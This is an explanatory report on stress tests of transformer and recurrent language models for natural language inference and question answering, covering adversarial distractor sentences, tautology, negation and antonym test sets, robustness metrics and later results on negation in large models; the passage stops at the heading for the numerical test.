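# Stress testing of transformer and recurrent language models on natural language inference and question answering

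## What is a stress test, and what tasks and models does it examine?

A stress test for language models is a test set that probes one specific weakness. Its makers alter items from an existing benchmark or create new items whose correct answers they know in advance, then check whether a model's accuracy drops. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives a simple example. A Wikipedia paragraph about the Super Bowl mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A system called BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Jia and Liang then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence concerns a different man, number and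 event, and the right answer is still Elway.

Most of the evidence discussed here comes from three studies. Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen question answering systems. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, applied the approach to natural language inference and tested six models. Both studies predate the transformer models that soon dominated the benchmarks. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran both sets of tests on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, then the state of the art, and compared the results with those of older recurrent networks.

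### The two tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For example, the premise that an air traffic controller received a third transmission from a flight at 8:34 entails that the controller got a third transmission. "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is neutral towards "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The boundaries between labels are not always clear, and one of the annotators who checked this last pair called it entailment.

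These pairs come from MultiNLI, a dataset of about 433,000 pairs introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). It draws on ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Crowdworkers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and random guessing scores about 33%. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. Test items from those five form the "matched" set, and items from the other five form the "mismatched" set, which tests whether a model can handle genres it wasn't trained on. For the development and test items, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority label became the final one. A single worker's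 label agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time, so a model that scores 90% matches the majority label about as often as a single worker does.

In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the span of the passage that answers the question. The standard dataset was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles and 107,785 questions. This report refers to version 1.1 throughout. One passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here and not a place. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and the interface disabled copying and pasting from the passage so that they would use their own words. Other workers then answered the development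 and test questions again, so each has several reference answers.

Two scores are in use. Exact match, as *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) defines it, is the percentage of predictions that are identical to any one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

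Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. If the reference is "gravity" and a model returns "under gravity", exact match is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. When there are several references, the score is based on the best match. F1 is never lower than exact match and is often much higher, so a table that mixes the two will mislead.

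The usual figures for human performance on SQuAD are 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human figure in September 2018. Jia and Liang ran their tests in the middle of that period, and Aspillaga and colleagues ran theirs after it.

### How recurrent networks and transformers process text

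The older systems in these studies are mostly long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a type of recurrent neural network. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time. It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and combines it with a running state, another vector that summarises everything processed so far. Learned gates, with values between 0 and 1, set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new word to add, and how much to pass on. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs one such network from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their states at each word. This design makes it hard to connect distant words. If the twentieth word of a sentence depends on the second, the network has to retain the information through eighteen updates of the state.

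A transformer has no running state. It processes all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) together, and links them through an operation called self-attention. For each token $i$, a layer of the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The weight of token $j$ in the new representation of token $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

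where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the new representation is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Any two tokens are thus one step apart, however many words lie between them. Each layer performs the operation several times in parallel, with different learned queries and keys, and the large models in these studies stack 24 layers.

A model's design affects how it compares two texts. Sentence encoders, which Naik and colleagues tested, turn the premise and hypothesis into separate vectors and compare them only at the end. BERT takes both as one sequence with a separator between them, so self-attention can link words in the hypothesis to words in the premise from the first layer on.

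### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the three transformers

The three transformers learn in two stages. Pre-training uses large amounts of ordinary, unlabelled text to give the network a general knowledge of words and their contexts. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled examples of one task. This second stage needs much less computation. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that it takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's processors for machine learning.

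BERT's main pre-training task is filling in blanks. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a placeholder symbol, and trains the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. It replaces a tenth of the selected tokens with random ones and leaves another tenth unchanged, because the placeholder never occurs in real tasks. In another task, the network receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original text. Devlin and colleagues added this task with NLI and question answering in mind, since both depend on the relation between two texts. The training text was a collection of books plus English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total.

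Fine-tuning adds very little to the network. For NLI, a special token at the front of the sequence ends up with a final vector $C$, and one new weight matrix $W$ turns it into probabilities for the three labels, $\text{softmax}(CW^\top)$. For question answering, the network learns a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. If $T_i$ is the final vector of token $i$, the probability that the answer begins there is

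$$P_i = \frac{\exp(S \cdot T_i)}{\sum_j \exp(S \cdot T_j)}$$

and $E$ serves in the same way for the end. The output is always some span of the passage, which is why an added sentence can supply a wrong answer.

XLNet changes the pre-training task. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, objected that BERT predicts each blank independently of the others. Their example is the phrase "New York is a city" with the first two words hidden. Write $c$ for the three words that remain visible. BERT's training objective is then

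$$\log p(\text{New} \mid c) + \log p(\text{York} \mid c)$$

so nothing in it connects "York" with "New". XLNet predicts hidden words one after another in a randomly chosen order, and each prediction can draw on the earlier ones:

$$\log p(\text{New} \mid c) + \log p(\text{York} \mid \text{New}, c)$$

XLNet varies the order in which it predicts words but keeps the sentence itself in its natural order. Over many random prediction orders, each word gets context from both sides. The method also needs no placeholder symbol. XLNet uses some techniques for long texts from an earlier model, Transformer-XL, and its full version was trained on roughly ten times as much text as BERT.

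RoBERTa is essentially BERT with better training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the architecture and the blank-filling task, but they used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, made the batches much larger, chose new blanks each time a text was repeated, and dropped the next-passage task. Trained only on the books and Wikipedia text that BERT used, RoBERTa scored 89.0% on the matched part of MultiNLI, against 86.6% for BERT. More text and longer training raised its score to 90.2%. Accuracy on unaltered test examples cannot show whether these changes also make a model more robust.

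### The recurrent baselines

Aspillaga and colleagues compared the transformers with four recurrent systems, two for each task. The simpler NLI system is the BiLSTM that Williams and colleagues published with their dataset. It averages its states over the words of each sentence to get one vector for the premise and one for the hypothesis, then predicts the label from the two vectors and simple combinations of them, such as their difference. The stronger one is Nie and Bansal's stacked BiLSTM, which has several BiLSTM layers with shortcut connections between them. It had the best result of any single model in a competition for sentence encoders on MultiNLI, described in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017).

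The question answering baselines are recurrent models with attention, not sentence encoders. Match-LSTM, from Wang and Jiang's (2016) *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, matches each word of the passage against the question, then predicts where the answer starts and ends. BiDAF (bidirectional attention flow) encodes the passage and question with BiLSTMs, then computes attention between them in both directions. Attention was therefore already in use before 2018. BERT and its successors used it throughout the network and pre-trained the whole network.

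The table gives the scores on unaltered development data that Aspillaga and colleagues report, in percent.

| Model | Type | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | transformer | 90.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 |
| XLNet | transformer | 89.2 | 89.1 | 85.2 |
| BERT | transformer | 86.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | recurrent | 74.2 | 74.8 | – |
| BiLSTM | recurrent | 70.2 | 70.8 | – |
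| Match-LSTM | recurrent | – | – | 60.8 |

BiDAF is omitted because Aspillaga and colleagues list its F1 score beside the other systems' exact match scores. The figure they give, 75.5, is the F1 score that Jia and Liang had reported for the single BiDAF model. Comparing it with Match-LSTM's exact match score of 60.8 makes BiDAF look far stronger than it was, since Match-LSTM's F1 score was 71.4.

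The clean and stressed figures for both BiLSTM models are identical to those of Naik and colleagues, so they are best treated as carried over from that work, not as new results. The transformers score slightly lower on SQuAD than their developers' versions. Liu and colleagues list exact match scores of 84.1% for BERT, 89.0% for XLNet and 88.9% for RoBERTa, which are 1.6 to 3.8 points higher. On MultiNLI the gap is at most 0.6 points.

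### Three classes of test

Naik and colleagues took the term "stress test" from engineering, where it means running a system beyond its normal operating capacity to find out where it breaks. To decide what to stress, they read through samples of 100 pairs that the stacked BiLSTM had misclassified and sorted the errors by apparent cause. In the matched sample, misleading word overlap between the sentences accounted for 29% and negation words for 13%, while 26% had no discernible cause at all. Six of the recurring troubles became test sets, which fall into three classes:

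- Competence tests require a specific skill, such as knowing that "I hate the Cinderella story" contradicts "I love the Cinderella story", or comparing two quantities.
- Distraction tests add irrelevant material, for instance a clause like "and true is true", which cannot affect what follows from what.
- Noise tests corrupt the spelling, as in "teh" for "the".

The scheme was designed for NLI, but it extends fairly easily to question answering. The Jeff Dean sentence fits the distraction category, and Aspillaga and colleagues also built noise tests by corrupting words in SQuAD passages. They ran no competence test for question answering.

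Naik and colleagues could not simply reuse Jia and Liang's method, because adding a sentence to a premise may change the correct label. With the added information, a hypothesis that was neutral may follow from the premise. They therefore added clauses that are tautologies, statements true in every circumstance. A premise $p$ joined to a tautology is logically equivalent to $p$ alone, so the label must stay the same.

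### Standard and adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang put the idea in a compact form. Let $f$ be a model, and let each test example consist of a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. Let $v$ be the score, here F1, that the model earns on one example. Standard accuracy is the average over the $n$ examples of the test set, where the subscript $i$ marks the $i$-th example:

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v((p_i, q_i, a_i), f)$$

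An adversary $A$ is a function that turns an example into a new example $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(A(p_i, q_i, a_i, f), f)$$

In the Super Bowl example, $A$ leaves $q$ and $a$ unchanged and replaces $p$ with $p + s$, where $s$ is the sentence about Jeff Dean. The model's score on that example falls from 1 to 0. Naik and colleagues use the same average for NLI, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

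Jia and Liang impose two conditions on an adversary. A human must still judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$, and the altered example must be close to the original in some sense. The first condition matters more, since it is not an error for a model to change its answer when the correct answer has changed. The adversary $A$ also takes the model $f$ as an input, so it may use the model under test to find the alteration that lowers its performance most. If it does, two models are no longer tested on the same examples, and comparing their adversarial scores means comparing their worst cases.

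### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive if a harmless change to its input alters its answer. In the well-known examples from image recognition, noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier assign a different label. The opposite failure is overstability, in which a model gives the same answer even though the meaning of its input has changed. Jia and Liang illustrate this with two sentences, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and the other about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words but describe different events, and an overstable model treats them as equivalent.

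Misspellings and added tautologies test for oversensitivity, and antonyms test for overstability. Jia and Liang also count the distracting sentence as a test for overstability, although it looks like a test for oversensitivity because the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. Their reasoning is sound, because the distracting sentence is the question turned into a statement with its names and numbers altered. A model that is misled by it has failed to detect that the alterations changed the meaning. The distinction matters in practice because training a model to ignore small changes might cure oversensitivity but make overstability worse.

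### Measuring the size of a failure

The plainest measure of damage is the fall in percentage points, but ten points mean more to a model that started at 60% than to one that started at 90%. Aspillaga and colleagues therefore report the relative drop:

$$D = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{altered score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

The negation test appends a clause containing "not" to every hypothesis. This lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on matched items from 90.0% to 59.0%, a relative drop of 34.4%.

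It would be natural to conclude that RoBERTa keeps about two thirds of its ability under this test. That is too generous, because a third of the answers would be right by luck. Above-chance retention takes the luck out:

$$R = \frac{\text{altered score} - \text{chance}}{\text{clean score} - \text{chance}}$$

With chance at 33.3%, RoBERTa goes from 56.7 points above chance to 25.7, and $R$ is about 45%. More than half of what it had beyond guessing is gone. (Always giving the most common label would score 35.4% on this set. With that as the floor, retention is 43%, so the choice hardly matters.)

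The relative drop also makes weak models look more robust than they are. Suppose one model starts at 90% and another at 60%, and a test reduces both to guessing, which gives about 33% accuracy on three-way NLI. Retention is 0 for both, but the relative drops are 63% and 44%, so the weaker model seems to have held up better. This affects any comparison between transformers and recurrent networks on NLI, because their clean scores differ by up to 20 points.

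In question answering, $R$ is approximately $1 - D$ because chance accuracy is close to zero: a passage of 120 words contains 7,260 possible spans. Neither formula is much use for the competence tests, which consist of newly constructed pairs with no clean version to compare against. Aspillaga and colleagues report plain accuracy for these tests.

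## What happens when an irrelevant clause is added to an inference pair?

The clause "and true is true", devised by Naik and colleagues, adds nothing to a hypothesis, but appending it lowered the accuracy of every NLI model in the 2018 and 2020 studies by 10 to 27 percentage points. BERT and RoBERTa lost about 25 points each, more than all but one of the 2018 models. A variant containing the word "not" lowered accuracy even more. Adding five copies of the original clause to the premise barely affected the transformers' accuracy.

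### From misclassified pairs to test sets

Naik and colleagues based the tests on mistakes the stacked BiLSTM made on 100 matched and 100 mismatched pairs. The table shows the percentage of these errors they attributed to each cause.

| Apparent cause | Matched | Mismatched | Became a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29 | 28 | yes |
| Negation words | 13 | 12 | yes |
| Real-world knowledge | 12 | 14 | no |
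| Ambiguous pair | 6 | 8 | no |
| Antonyms | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Numerical reasoning | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Length mismatch | 3 | 6 | yes |
| Grammar and spelling | 3 | 4 | spelling only |
| Unknown | 26 | 20 | no |

The stress tests exclude pairs that require world knowledge because building a large set of them would take human effort. They also exclude ambiguous pairs because no model can reasonably be expected to handle them.

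When the sentences shared many words, the model tended to predict entailment. For example, it predicted that "could it not result in a decline in Postal Service volumes across-the-board?" entails "There may not be a decline in Postal Service volumes across-the-board", though the correct label is neutral. When the sentences shared few words, it tended to predict neutral, even for true entailments. Negation words made it more likely to predict contradiction. A premise about dwindling enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* entails that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended", but the model labelled the pair a contradiction, apparently because of the "no".

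These percentages are rough. The length mismatch test is based on three errors in one sample and six in the other, and the causes are the readers' best guesses. The samples also contain only errors, so they can't show how often the model handled a pair with "not" correctly. Tests modelled on one system's mistakes are also likely to lower that system's accuracy the most, and the stacked BiLSTM did have the lowest accuracy of the nine models on the word overlap and negation tests.

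### Why a tautology leaves the label unchanged

Joining a tautology $t$ to a premise $p$ or a hypothesis $h$ gives an equivalent sentence:

$$p \land t \equiv p \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \land t \equiv h$$

Replacing a sentence with an equivalent one cannot change what follows from what, so all three labels survive, whichever sentence receives the tautology.

Adding an ordinary clause to a hypothesis can change the correct label. "Tim bought cement and sand" entails "Tim bought cement", but not "Tim bought cement and Ann bought bricks", because the premise contains nothing about Ann. The label changes from entailment to neutral, as it normally does when a hypothesis gains an extra claim, because the premise has to support both parts. A model that treats the tautology "true is true" as another claim that needs support will therefore predict neutral for pairs that are really entailments.

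Adding a clause to the premise is less likely to change the correct label than adding one to the hypothesis. Whatever follows from a statement still follows from that statement plus another, so entailment and contradiction pairs keep their labels even if the new clause adds information, and only neutral pairs can change.

Naik and colleagues made three sets by applying one alteration each to every pair in the MultiNLI development data. Take the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent":

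- In the word overlap test, the hypothesis becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true".
- In the negation test, it becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true".
- In the length mismatch test, the hypothesis stays as it was, and the premise gets "and true is true" five times, which makes it twenty words longer.

Despite its name, the word overlap test lowers the overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. It tests whether a model tends to predict neutral when the sentences share few words. HANS, a later test set, covers the opposite tendency. In the example, three of the hypothesis's six words also occur in the premise: "history", "has" and "turbulent". The proportion falls to three of ten in the word overlap version and three of eleven in the negation version. It stays at three of six in the length mismatch version, which leaves the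 hypothesis unchanged. Naik and colleagues count both word overlap and length mismatch as tests of reduced similarity between the sentences, but only the word overlap test makes the hypothesis look less supported.

People usually add a clause because it is relevant, so a pointless one could confuse humans as well. Naik and colleagues therefore had three annotators label altered pairs. The annotators' labels agreed with the official ones for 91% of word overlap pairs and 85% of length mismatch pairs, close to the 88.7% for single workers on unaltered MultiNLI pairs. The annotators judged two of 100 altered samples ungrammatical, both for reasons unrelated to the added clause.

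The paper reports no such label check for the negation set, which lowers the models' performance most. Agreement was probably high there too, since "and false is not true" is so similar to "and true is true". But "false is not true" takes a little more thought, and human performance on this test is unknown.

### What the models lost

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the matched figure before the slash and the mismatched figure after it. The transformer results come from Aspillaga and colleagues, and the other results come from Naik and colleagues.

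| Model | Unaltered | Length mismatch | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 / 89.7 | 87.5 / 88.2 | 64.3 / 62.3 | 59.0 / 58.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 / 89.1 | 87.2 / 87.5 | 71.0 / 68.9 | 60.0 / 59.5 |
| BERT | 86.0 / 86.1 | 83.7 / 84.6 | 61.2 / 56.8 | 57.3 / 57.6 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 / 74.8 | 48.2 / 47.3 | 47.2 / 47.1 | 39.5 / 40.0 |
| Gated-attention BiLSTM | 73.7 / 72.8 | 63.7 / 65.0 | 58.3 / 58.4 | 52.4 / 52.2 |
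| RiverCorners | 71.3 / 71.6 | 48.6 / 49.6 | 53.7 / 54.4 | 49.5 / 50.4 |
| InferSent | 70.3 / 70.6 | 58.7 / 59.4 | 50.0 / 50.2 | 46.8 / 46.6 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 / 70.8 | 49.7 / 51.2 | 57.0 / 58.5 | 51.4 / 51.9 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 / 64.2 | 48.0 / 49.3 | 53.6 / 55.6 | 43.7 / 44.2 |

The gated-attention BiLSTM is an ensemble of stacked BiLSTMs that also builds word vectors from letters, and it had the best overall result in the 2017 competition. RiverCorners and InferSent each use a single BiLSTM layer, and RiverCorners adds attention within each sentence. The bag-of-words model adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, so it has no information about their order.

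Transformers lose 2 or 3 points on the length mismatch test, while the older models lose 10 to 26. RoBERTa and XLNet score slightly above the 85% agreement of the human annotators. A plausible reason for the gap between transformers and older models is that a sentence encoder has to compress the premise and twenty uninformative words into a single vector before comparing anything, while a transformer can link each word of the hypothesis directly to the relevant words of the premise. Neither study isolated this effect.

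The transformers' advantage shrinks much more when the clause is added to the hypothesis. RoBERTa's lead over the gated-attention BiLSTM falls from 16.3 points on unaltered matched pairs to 6.0 points on the word overlap test. BERT leads by 2.9 points on the matched half of the test, but on the mismatched half it scores 56.8%, lower than both the gated-attention and the plain BiLSTM. All three transformers score 2.0 to 4.4 points lower on this test when the genre is unfamiliar, although genre barely affects their scores on unaltered pairs.

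Naik and colleagues suggest that gated attention helped the ensemble ignore distractions. That may be right, but the ensemble differs from the other models in several ways, and RiverCorners, which also has attention, does worse than the plain BiLSTM on all three tests.

### One copy or five

The length mismatch test adds five copies of the clause to the premise, while the word overlap test adds one copy to the hypothesis. To separate the effects of position and repetition, Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to either the premise or the hypothesis, one to five times, and tested XLNet on every version. Adding the clause to the premise did not noticeably reduce accuracy, regardless of the number of copies. Adding one copy to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further copy until it was almost back at its original level. Results for BERT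 and RoBERTa were similar.

So whether the clause is in the premise or the hypothesis matters more than its length. Logically, this difference is expected, because extra material in the premise usually doesn't change the label, but an extra claim in the hypothesis usually does.

It is harder to explain why accuracy recovers with five copies. The recovery is strong evidence that the transformers don't predict neutral just because fewer of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. If they did, five copies would be worse than one, since in the example about the turbulent history the share of supported words would fall from three in ten to three in twenty-six. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that low lexical similarity isn't enough to distract these models, which "can discern the tautologies anyway", but that is hard to reconcile with the 20-point drop from a single copy. They also inspected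 the attention weights and found nothing unusual.

Another possibility is that one copy still resembles an ordinary claim, while five in a row resemble nothing in the training data except filler, so the network gives them little weight. This guess could be tested by adding five different tautologies instead of five identical ones. If repetition marks the clause as filler, accuracy should stay low when the tautologies differ. Repeating "and false is not true" in the same way would also help, but the experiment covered only the version without "not".

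### Which model is the most robust?

Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that the transformers are more robust than the recurrent networks, but their own relative drops do not support this when the clause is added to the hypothesis. The next table shows the relative drop and above-chance retention, which corrects for lucky guesses. All figures are percentages for matched pairs. Aspillaga and colleagues report the drops for the transformers and for the plain and stacked BiLSTMs. The remaining drops and all retention figures are calculated from the accuracies above, with chance at one third.

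| Model | Word overlap: drop | Word overlap: retention | Negation: drop | Negation: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 28.5 | 54.6 | 34.4 | 45.3 |
| XLNet | 20.4 | 67.4 | 32.7 | 47.7 |
| BERT | 28.8 | 52.9 | 33.4 | 45.5 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 36.4 | 33.9 | 46.8 | 15.1 |
| Gated-attention BiLSTM | 20.9 | 61.8 | 28.9 | 47.2 |
| RiverCorners | 24.7 | 53.6 | 30.6 | 42.6 |
| InferSent | 28.9 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
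| Plain BiLSTM | 18.8 | 64.2 | 26.8 | 49.0 |
| Bag of words | 15.6 | 67.2 | 31.2 | 34.4 |

The bag of words, the weakest model on clean data, has the smallest relative drop on the word overlap test. The plain BiLSTM has a smaller relative drop than all three transformers on both the word overlap and negation tests. These results arise partly because relative drop favours weak models. Retention, the share of above-chance accuracy a model keeps, corrects for this. By retention, the bag of words falls from fourth place to eighth on the negation test, but the plain BiLSTM stays at the top, just ahead of XLNet. On word overlap, the BiLSTM retains more than RoBERTa and BERT, and on the mismatched half it also retains more than XLNet (67.2% against 63.8%).

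The comparison also depends on the choice of baselines. One of the two that Aspillaga and colleagues used, the stacked BiLSTM, is by far the most fragile of the 2018 models on these two tests. If they had used the gated-attention ensemble instead, both of their baselines would have retained more than RoBERTa and BERT.

Absolute accuracy matters most to someone who needs correct labels, and the transformers have the highest accuracy nearly everywhere. Retention measures how much of a model's skill depends on the input having no irrelevant additions. When the clause is added to the premise, the transformers retain about 96%, compared with 75% for the best older model. As a group, they retain no more than a simple network without pre-training when the clause is added to the hypothesis.

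Retention may understate RoBERTa's robustness. RoBERTa's accuracy on the clean pairs is about 20 points higher than the plain BiLSTM's, and the extra pairs it gets right are presumably harder. If models are also more likely to get hard pairs wrong when the input changes, RoBERTa's retention could be lower even though it is steadier on every pair that both models can solve. Comparing the models on only those shared pairs would settle the matter, but neither study reports that comparison.

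### Does the negation test measure negation?

On matched pairs, the negation test lowers accuracy more than the word overlap test does for all nine models, and more than the length mismatch test does for all but RiverCorners and the plain BiLSTM. Two comparisons are evidence against the explanation that negation words confuse the models.

The word overlap test has the same structure without the "not", and it produces most of the same loss. BERT loses 28.7 points on the negation test and 24.8 on the word overlap test, or 86% as much. The figure is 83% for RoBERTa, 70% for the plain BiLSTM, 62% for XLNet and 50% for the bag of words. The rest of the loss could come from "not", from "false" or from the one extra word. A second negated tautology would help separate these causes. Naik and colleagues wrote one, "green is not red", but they report results on it only for models they had retrained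 on the original clause.

The direction of the errors supports the same conclusion. Naik and colleagues found that the negation test made the 2018 models wrongly label more pairs neutral. It did not increase false contradictions, as it should have if "not" worked as a cue for contradiction, which it seems to have done in the *Lion King* pair. They give exact shares only for the other two tests. On word overlap, false neutrals rose from a little over a third of all errors to between 74% and 86% for five of the six models, and from 33% to 43% for the stacked BiLSTM. They argue that the added words make the sentences less similar, and that this outweighs the effect of the negation word. A model that looks for support for every claim in the hypothesis would also be expected to make these errors, because it would find no support for "false is not true".

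For the transformers, Aspillaga and colleagues report 93% "E-N" errors (entailment predicted as neutral) for BERT on the negation test and 91% for XLNet, but 85% "N-E" errors (neutral predicted as entailment) for RoBERTa. They don't define what these are percentages of, but these percentages cannot be shares of all errors. BERT gets 42.7% of the matched pairs wrong, and 93% of that is 39.7% of all matched pairs. There aren't that many entailment pairs, since even the most common label accounts for only 35.4% of the total. The same calculation rules out this reading for XLNet.

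The 93% has two other possible readings. It may be the share of all entailment pairs that BERT labelled neutral, which would mean BERT got almost the whole class wrong. Or it may be the share of BERT's misclassified entailment pairs that it labelled neutral rather than contradiction. In that case, RoBERTa's 85% would describe only which wrong label it tended to give neutral pairs, not how often it mislabelled them.

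Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the extra words "false" and "not" may be responsible. But each model's errors keep the same direction on the word overlap test, which contains neither word: 83% E-N for BERT, 61% E-N for XLNet and 89% N-E for RoBERTa. It is unclear why RoBERTa errs in the opposite direction from BERT, which has the same architecture. Accidentally swapping the labels "entailment" and "neutral" when counting RoBERTa's errors would produce this reversal, and the published figures don't rule that out.

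*ESNLIR* (Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique, 2025) gives some indirect evidence from Spanish. It translated the three tautology tests and ran them on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. When the negation test added "y falso no es verdadero" to the hypothesis, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 57.5% on entailment pairs and rose from 69.5% to 74.4% on neutral pairs. The other two tests changed accuracy in the same directions, which suggests that the model drifts towards predicting neutral, as BERT and XLNet do. The results are only loosely comparable, because the dataset has four labels and takes its neutral pairs from separate paragraphs, so unrelated content is a good sign of neutrality there. Length mismatch lowered overall accuracy the most, by about 6 points, compared with 4 for negation and 1 for word overlap. Padding the premise barely affected the 2020 transformers, but that evidently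 isn't true of every transformer and every training set.

### What is known of current models

Nobody appears to have published results for the large language models of 2025 and 2026 on the three original sets, but there is newer work on the two suspected causes, low similarity and negation.

In an updated version of *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) looked for surface cues that still sway GPT-5.1. On 3,000 MultiNLI pairs whose premise and hypothesis had little similarity in meaning, split equally among the three labels, GPT-5.1 labelled 44.0% neutral and only 24.7% entailment. On very similar pairs, it favoured entailment, at 40.7%. They report the same pattern for word overlap, with low overlap favouring neutral and high overlap favouring entailment. The bias towards neutral that Naik and colleagues inferred in 2018 therefore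 persists in a much stronger model, although a shift of about ten points is far smaller than the changes on the tautology tests.

They also built items that combine several cues for entailment. With three cues and extended reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 scored 87.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 82.3%. With five cues, the models scored 57.1% and 63.4%. The labels may explain part of this fall. In the neutral items, the premise states the occupation of a person with a unisex name, and the hypothesis begins with "He". The official label is neutral because the premise doesn't reveal the person's gender. Many readers would take "he" to be the person just named, and a model that does so gets the neutral third of the items wrong and cannot score above 67%.

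Among studies of negation, *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original question. The researchers gave models up to three simple statements and a claim, such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. In one experiment with three statements, they added or removed a "not" in one of the two irrelevant ones. Qwen3-8B kept its answer in 98.9% of cases and Phi-4 Mini in 92.1%. Both are small open models chosen for close study because they did well on the basic task. Four of the seven models tested scored below 60% when the claim and the statement described different events.

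Natural sentences were harder. Doan and colleagues used 155 MultiNLI pairs that each had four versions, with neither sentence, only the first, only the second or both negated. Here the "not" changes the correct label. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the items correctly but got all four versions right for only 54.8% of the pairs. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%.

Larger commercial models also mishandle negation, at least in question answering. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the model had answered the ordinary version correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The open models they tested repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. A model that fails in this way can still pass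 the 2018 negation test, because that test requires the model to ignore the "not".

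## Can the models handle antonyms and numbers?

The transformers did much better than the recurrent networks on antonyms and numbers, but they were not reliable at either. On matched antonym pairs, XLNet scored 74.7%, BERT 64.6% and RoBERTa 63.9%, while the stacked and plain BiLSTMs scored 15.1% and 13.2%. On numbers, no model in the 2018 and 2020 studies scored above 65%. Some of the shortfall comes from wrong labels in the tests, and retraining the same model changes its score on the numerical test by several points.

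### Building the antonym test

Naik and colleagues processed every premise and hypothesis in the MultiNLI development data separately. They used the Lesk algorithm to estimate the intended meaning of each noun and adjective by comparing dictionary definitions with the surrounding words. They then replaced the word with an antonym from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. The original and altered sentences form a pair, such as "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" and the same sentence with "success". This produced 1,561 matched and 1,734 mismatched pairs, all labelled contradiction.

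The contradiction label is sometimes wrong. For example, "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" doesn't contradict the same sentence with "no" in place of "yes". Three annotators checked 100 pairs, and at least two of them accepted the label for 86%. A flawless model should therefore score about 86%, though with only 100 pairs checked, the true figure could easily be 80% or 90%.

A bigger problem is that every pair has the same label, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100% without knowing any antonyms. The test has no control pairs, such as ones where a synonym replaces the word and the answer is entailment. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a model understands antonyms than a low score is that it doesn't.

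### Building the numerical test

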